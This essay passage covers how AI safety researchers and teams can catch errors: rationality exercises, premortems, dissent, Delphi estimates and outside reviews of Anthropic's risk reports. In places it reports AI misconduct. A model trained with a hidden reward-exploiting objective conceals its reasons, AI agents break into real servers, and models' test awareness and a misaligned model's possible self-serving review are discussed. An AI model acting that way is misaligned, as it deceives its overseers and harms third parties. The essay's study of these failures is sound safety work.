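Arnold calls his broader project "feedbackloop-first rationality". If the feedback available to safety researchers is poor, he wants to invent better feedback and train on that. *Rationality Research Report* describes six weeks of trying out exercises. Most last about three hours and have a definite answer, but people have to work out their own approach. The subjects are as different as possible, so that people practise transferring skills between them. Between exercises, they apply the same methods to their own plans.

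One source of exercises is *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that depend more on understanding than on calculation. On his first puzzle, Arnold tried several approaches, built models and looked for considerations he had missed. This felt productive, but his answer was wrong. His study partner relied on thought experiments and got it right. Arnold concluded that his feeling of progress had not matched his real progress, which is a useful lesson for researchers who don't get quick feedback.

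Arnold also asked people to find a bug in a small program without running it, and to answer graduate-level science questions. In another exercise, they made at least five plans for reaching their goals, listed the assumptions behind each plan and estimated its value. Arnold made many predictions about his project and his own thinking. The puzzle exercise trains the related habit of asking how you expect a plan to surprise you, then fixing any problems you think of before you start.

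Arnold needed about 40 hours over two weeks to become noticeably better at *Thinking Physics* problems, and he says the evidence he has heard of for transfer between subjects is weak. He still hopes that general skill at strategy can be taught, because intelligence tests give people only a few minutes per question, which leaves little room for planning. To check, he would like someone else to write test questions in subjects he knows nothing about, since a teacher who also writes the test may end up teaching to it. In 2024 he said he had not yet achieved an outcome that clearly showed his approach helped.

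### Workshops and mentors

The best-known earlier attempt came from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught techniques for thinking and planning in four-day workshops. With MIRI, it also ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which combined such techniques with discussions of AI. As Arnold understands it, CFAR taught many techniques in the hope that each person would find one to three immediately useful. CFAR surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year later, and found improvements in things like life satisfaction. But this comparison had no control group, and people can become more satisfied with life without getting better at judging evidence.

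Arnold criticises one phase of CFAR's work, when some of its leaders wanted to teach rationality for its own sake but also hoped this would reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it is hard to help people discover their true goals while visibly hoping those goals will involve AI. The problem seems greater for a workshop that is openly about AI risk. Participants may leave more worried because they have reasoned well, or because everyone around them was worried.

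He still credits CFAR with bringing together many people who could think sanely about important subjects. But he attributes this partly to recruitment and a shared culture, and says people could easily fool themselves about that kind of success. If CFAR attracted people who were already thoughtful, they would have done good work even if the workshops had taught them nothing. Arnold plans to teach a few closely related skills over one or two weeks, then hold weekly practice sessions for 6 to 12 months.

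Neel Nanda expects researchers to learn judgement mostly by doing research. In his 2025 advice on research taste, he recommends learning from mentors and recording predictions. A researcher may wait months to discover whether a project was a good choice, but a mentor can give an opinion the same day. Researchers can learn more from each conversation if they guess the mentor's answer first and ask for the reasons when they are wrong. They can also predict the result of each experiment before they run it.

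Learning to predict a mentor is sensible and takes little effort, but the student will also pick up the mentor's mistakes. Some of those mistakes may be large, since experts in the study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at choosing between two plausible research ideas. Recording predictions helps to correct them if experiments can settle the question. Arnold expects researchers to develop decent taste in their own field by trial and error, but doubts that it transfers to a new one. He thinks everyone is guessing about which research will prevent a catastrophe, but he has more hope for people who have worked on several kinds of problem and learned from mentors who disagree with each other.

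To find out whether any of this improves safety research, the fellowship programmes that match new researchers with mentors could run a trial together. They would randomly assign fellows to three groups. The first would get an hour of probability training and then keep a prediction log for a year, the second would take a course of exercises like Arnold's with weekly practice, and the third would get the same number of extra hours with their mentors. A year later, all the fellows would forecast the results of experiments that other teams had planned but not yet run, and would review a set of safety plans, some sound and some with planted flaws. Independent teams would also try to replicate each fellow's main result, without knowing which training the fellow had received. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would need about 175 people in each group,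 so it would probably have to run over several years. If the first group made better forecasts but found no more flaws, the programmes should teach probability as a tool for estimating risks and look for other ways to train foresight. If neither course beat extra time with mentors on any measure, the programmes should use the hours for mentoring.

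## Which team practices catch errors that individuals miss?

People disagree about whether good judgement comes from individuals or from the groups and rules around them. Coral, the security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogues, would give a dangerous project to one of the few people with a security mindset. Supporters of scored forecasting put more trust in procedures, because the median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Paul Christiano's builder-breaker game is also a procedure, in which the breaker has to attack every proposal, however good it looks.

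A group of sensible researchers can still reach the wrong conclusion. In 1954 an American doctor, E. D. Palmer, examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which was a reasonable response to a large study, and the idea did not regain support until the 1980s. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce computer models of scientific communities. In his models, communities where everyone immediately sees everyone else's results settle on a false theory more often than communities with fewer connections or more stubborn members. A stubborn researcher may therefore help a team even if their own judgment is poor.

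A team also needs its members to report the errors they notice. Suppose five people read a safety plan, and each has an independent 30% chance of spotting its main flaw. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each person who spots it keeps quiet half the time, the chance that the team learns of it falls to 56%. If all five share the assumption that hides the flaw, having five readers is hardly better than having one.

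### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem and described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A leader explains the plan, then asks the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the leader, until every reason has been recorded. Afterwards the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

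Because people write alone, the first speaker cannot set the topic for everyone else. Assuming that the failure has already happened also makes criticism part of the job, so a junior member can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Before the misconfigured hacking tests, for example, a team could have supposed that Claude had broken into a real company's server and asked each member to explain how. Somebody might well have written that the simulation was connected to the internet, although that is easy to say in hindsight.

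Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%, and many guides to the premortem repeat the figure. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which cannot support so strong a claim. Participants explained imagined events, so nobody could check whether their reasons were correct, and they were not reviewing their own plans. They gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. A leader who runs a premortem should therefore present the plan's failure as certain, since asking "what might go wrong?" leaves the outcome open.

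Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic and randomly assigned them to a premortem or to one of several alternatives, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the alternatives did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as most do, but the experiment could not show that they ended up with the right amount. Canadian analysts became less confident after a calibration course even on questions where they had already been too cautious. Klein also had an interest in the result. This evidence is enough to justify spending an hour on a premortem, but no good study shows that teams that use it have fewer failures.

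### Barak's account of a bad 2030

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, published something close to a premortem for the whole field in July 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he supposes that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly for the United States or for humanity, and groups the possible causes. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, or lose control of it. A few people might use it to seize power, or authoritarian countries might gain an advantage. The last group is the "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine, and he guesses that this is the most likely kind of bad outcome.

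His example of a hot mess begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and bars new models from general release. The best models run only inside AI companies and for national security. Rumours about them spread, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

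In this story, a safety measure is one of the steps towards disaster. Someone who listed the dangers one by one would probably recommend keeping powerful models away from the public to guard against terrorism, but Barak noticed that this could also concentrate power and frighten rival countries. He therefore looks for measures that would help in most of his scenarios, such as better alignment research, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and AI tools for the people who oversee governments.

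The essay also shows why a premortem needs a team. Barak defines the hot mess partly as a catch-all, so it may seem the most likely family only because it is the broadest. His remedies fit views he already held, including support for releasing models widely and learning from their use. His employer also works this way. Yudkowsky would have given most of the space to loss of control, and a critic of the AI companies might have listed wide release as a step towards disaster. If the three had written their lists separately and then read them out, each would have had to address causes the others took seriously.

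### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the others favour. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups with one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. In a related 2001 experiment, Nemeth's team found that an assigned advocate led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. People who know that a critic is playing a part may feel they have considered the other side just by listening politely.

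An assigned critic seems better than none. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues asked groups to recommend a business strategy, and those with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than those that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier. A safety team that wants criticism should look first for someone who already doubts the plan, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody does. Sincere dissent has limits too. In 2023, people worried about AI risk debated it with sceptics for eight weeks, and neither side changed its estimates much.

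Free discussion tends not to bring out what only one member knows. Psychologists have studied this by giving each member of a group some facts that the whole group has and some that nobody else has, so that the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that members mostly talked about the facts they all shared. These groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

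Structured group estimates are meant to keep people from withholding what they know because their colleagues seem to disagree. Suppose five researchers have to estimate the chance that a test environment is connected to the internet. They first write down separate estimates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 20%. The median is 2%, but a team that stopped there would miss important information. They ask the person who said 20% to explain, and learn that a contractor changed the network settings last week. Everyone then estimates again, privately, and the team takes the new median. In an open discussion, the same person might have heard two colleagues say 2% and decided that the contractor wasn't worth mentioning.

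In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues compared several procedures and got the most accurate estimates from people who judged alone, talked and then judged again. There is more evidence on the Delphi method, in which people exchange anonymous written estimates over several rounds without meeting. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so it is uncertain how much a safety team would gain. But having people write down a number before anyone speaks takes only a few minutes.

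### Forecasts on record and blind audits

A team that publishes its forecasts cannot later reinterpret what it expected. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned and published forecasts of AI progress. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%. Steinhardt himself had found their forecasts for later years surprisingly high. Anyone could compare the forecasts with the results, and he published an account of the miss in 2022.

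Blind audits test whether a team can find a problem that somebody else knows is there. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They taught it about a set of supposed flaws in the system that scores AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited other flaws on the list, though it usually did not disclose why. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

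This exercise gives much better evidence about the auditors than a real audit could, because Marks knew the right answer. It also suggests that auditors do worse when a company only lets them query a model, although one team's failure isn't enough to measure how much worse. The teams had an advantage over real auditors because they knew there was something odd to find. An exercise in which half the models were normal would show how often auditors report hidden objectives that don't exist.

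### What outside reviewers have caught

Anthropic began pairing its risk assessments with reviews in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review by two of their colleagues and an independent review by METR. METR's later reviews show what an outside reviewer can add.

METR (2026) caught a simple error when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the models, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". This matters in a small survey, because even if all of 15 people say no, the true share who would say yes could be as high as 18%. METR also criticised the survey's wording, because it had found in earlier research that people give poorly calibrated answers to such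 questions.

The same review found that Anthropic had asked whether its models could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that they might greatly speed it up first. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models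 might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning, which readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic's authors had seen the same examples, so here the reviewers contributed a different judgement of known facts. This difference matters because a low risk that depends on limited ability will rise as models improve.

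In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over models' awareness of being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

Preparing for a reviewer can itself expose mistakes. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set that their first search for hacking incidents had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

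Reviewers still depend on what a company knows and is willing to show. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that, in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic did redact most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because publishing it might speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore could not check the conclusions METR published.

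Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An accountant, by contrast, can check a company's books against settled rules. She wants the evidence to be public so that many researchers can argue over what it means and develop better methods.

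Reviewers' independence is a further problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever access it grants. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But its reviewers published criticisms that embarrassed Anthropic, so their ties have not made them useless as a check on the company's reasoning. Errors that reviewers and the company both make because they think alike are harder to rule out.

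### AI forecasters as a second opinion

A team can also consult an AI forecaster, which is usually a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long process of research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival service gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The explanation for the 7% listed requirements that all had to be met, a form of reasoning that Yudkowsky criticised as the multiple stage fallacy. Alexander cannot learn until 2040 whether any of these estimates was close.

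Machines have nearly caught up with good human forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events in the first months of 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. According to Metaculus, the professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 lead was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score relative to the professionals'.

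The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a different test. Some of that test's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models may be repeating that price, since the Institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between it and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument, but an outside analysis partly supports its objection. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August clearly beat the market price it was given, once he allowed for the number of forecasters. The median of the human superforecasters did not clearly beat it either. Copying the price is a sensible way to score well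 on such questions, but it doesn't help a safety team, whose questions rarely have a market price.

If every team consults the same few models, they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose n people make estimates whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ with one another. The variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten people's errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average is 0.28σ². If they all consult the same model before answering, and it halves the variance of each person's error but raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance of the average becomes 0.5 × 0.64σ², or 0.32σ². The group's average is then slightly less accurate, even though each person's judgment has improved considerably. These figures are invented, but they show why a field can lose accuracy while everyone in it can truthfully report that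 the model helped them.

Teams can reduce this danger by counting the model's answer as one estimate among several in a structured process. Members write down their own numbers first, then read the model's answer and reasons, and look up anything they had not considered. Two services built on the same underlying model should count as little more than one estimate.

A model's opinion is least useful on whether that model can be trusted. In a section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. Claude might well catch an arithmetic error or a missing case. But if it were misaligned in the way the report is meant to rule out, it might also leave out anything that would reveal this, so its approval should barely increase anyone's confidence.

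### A small field with shared assumptions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that mutually reinforcing practices sustain AI safety as a field. Web forums and career advisers bring people in, AI forecasters tell them the problem is urgent, and research programmes and prize competitions reward work on it. These people then spread through companies, universities and government. Any field recruits people who think its subject matters, but in AI safety the same people also estimate how much it matters. A newcomer who finds everyone in agreement may mistake that for independent confirmation.

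Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also points to shared funding and personal ties. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and work beside one another. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

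Transformer's reporter gives examples of problems this may have caused. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. A group of researchers compared work on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into anecdotes. They warned that most papers on scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors, in a close-knit community that has argued human-level AI and superintelligence could arrive soon.

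The people Transformer interviewed answered some of these criticisms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Overworked academic reviewers also increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. The forums produce quick, detailed criticism, which most journals don't. The field has also corrected itself in public at least once, when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its main line of research and explained why.

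These replies justify the speed better than the closed group. A forum can find a mistake within hours if one of its members is inclined to look for it, but it has no members who reject the premises they all share. Adding one researcher from another field to a team may therefore catch more errors than adding several from the same field, even if the outsider knows less about AI, though nobody has measured this.

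### When speaking up is costly

People who see an error may still say nothing. In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in hospital units and found, to her surprise, that the better-led units seemed to make more of them, probably because nurses there felt safe enough to report their mistakes. Similarly, a safety team with no recorded near misses may be very careful, or its members may be too afraid to report them.

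At AI companies, the fear can be about getting work published as well as keeping one's job. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers mostly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts from people who left, but if they are accurate, this review process would bias the published evidence even if every paper were correct.

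In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term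 interests.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about secrets, and someone can break them with good intentions. But the researchers also wrote that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement, and that could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong can stay safe only by telling outside evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by publishing the rule they broke and saying plainly what staff may tell METR.

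Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers could test their reviewers, as they test their models, to find out which of these practices work. Someone outside the review would plant twenty errors in an old risk report, such as a miscounted survey answer, a missing set of transcripts and a conclusion that depends on an unstated assumption. Different reviewers would then have the same number of hours to find them: teams of five that hold a premortem, teams that include a known sceptic, outsiders from fields such as aviation safety, and an AI model. The most important comparison is with five people who work alone and never meet, because any team of five should beat one person just by having more people looking. If the five people's combined list is as good as the premortem team's, companies can skip the meeting and ask more people. If the outsiders find errors that every insider missed, companies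 should give more outsiders access, even though they will take longer to learn the subject.
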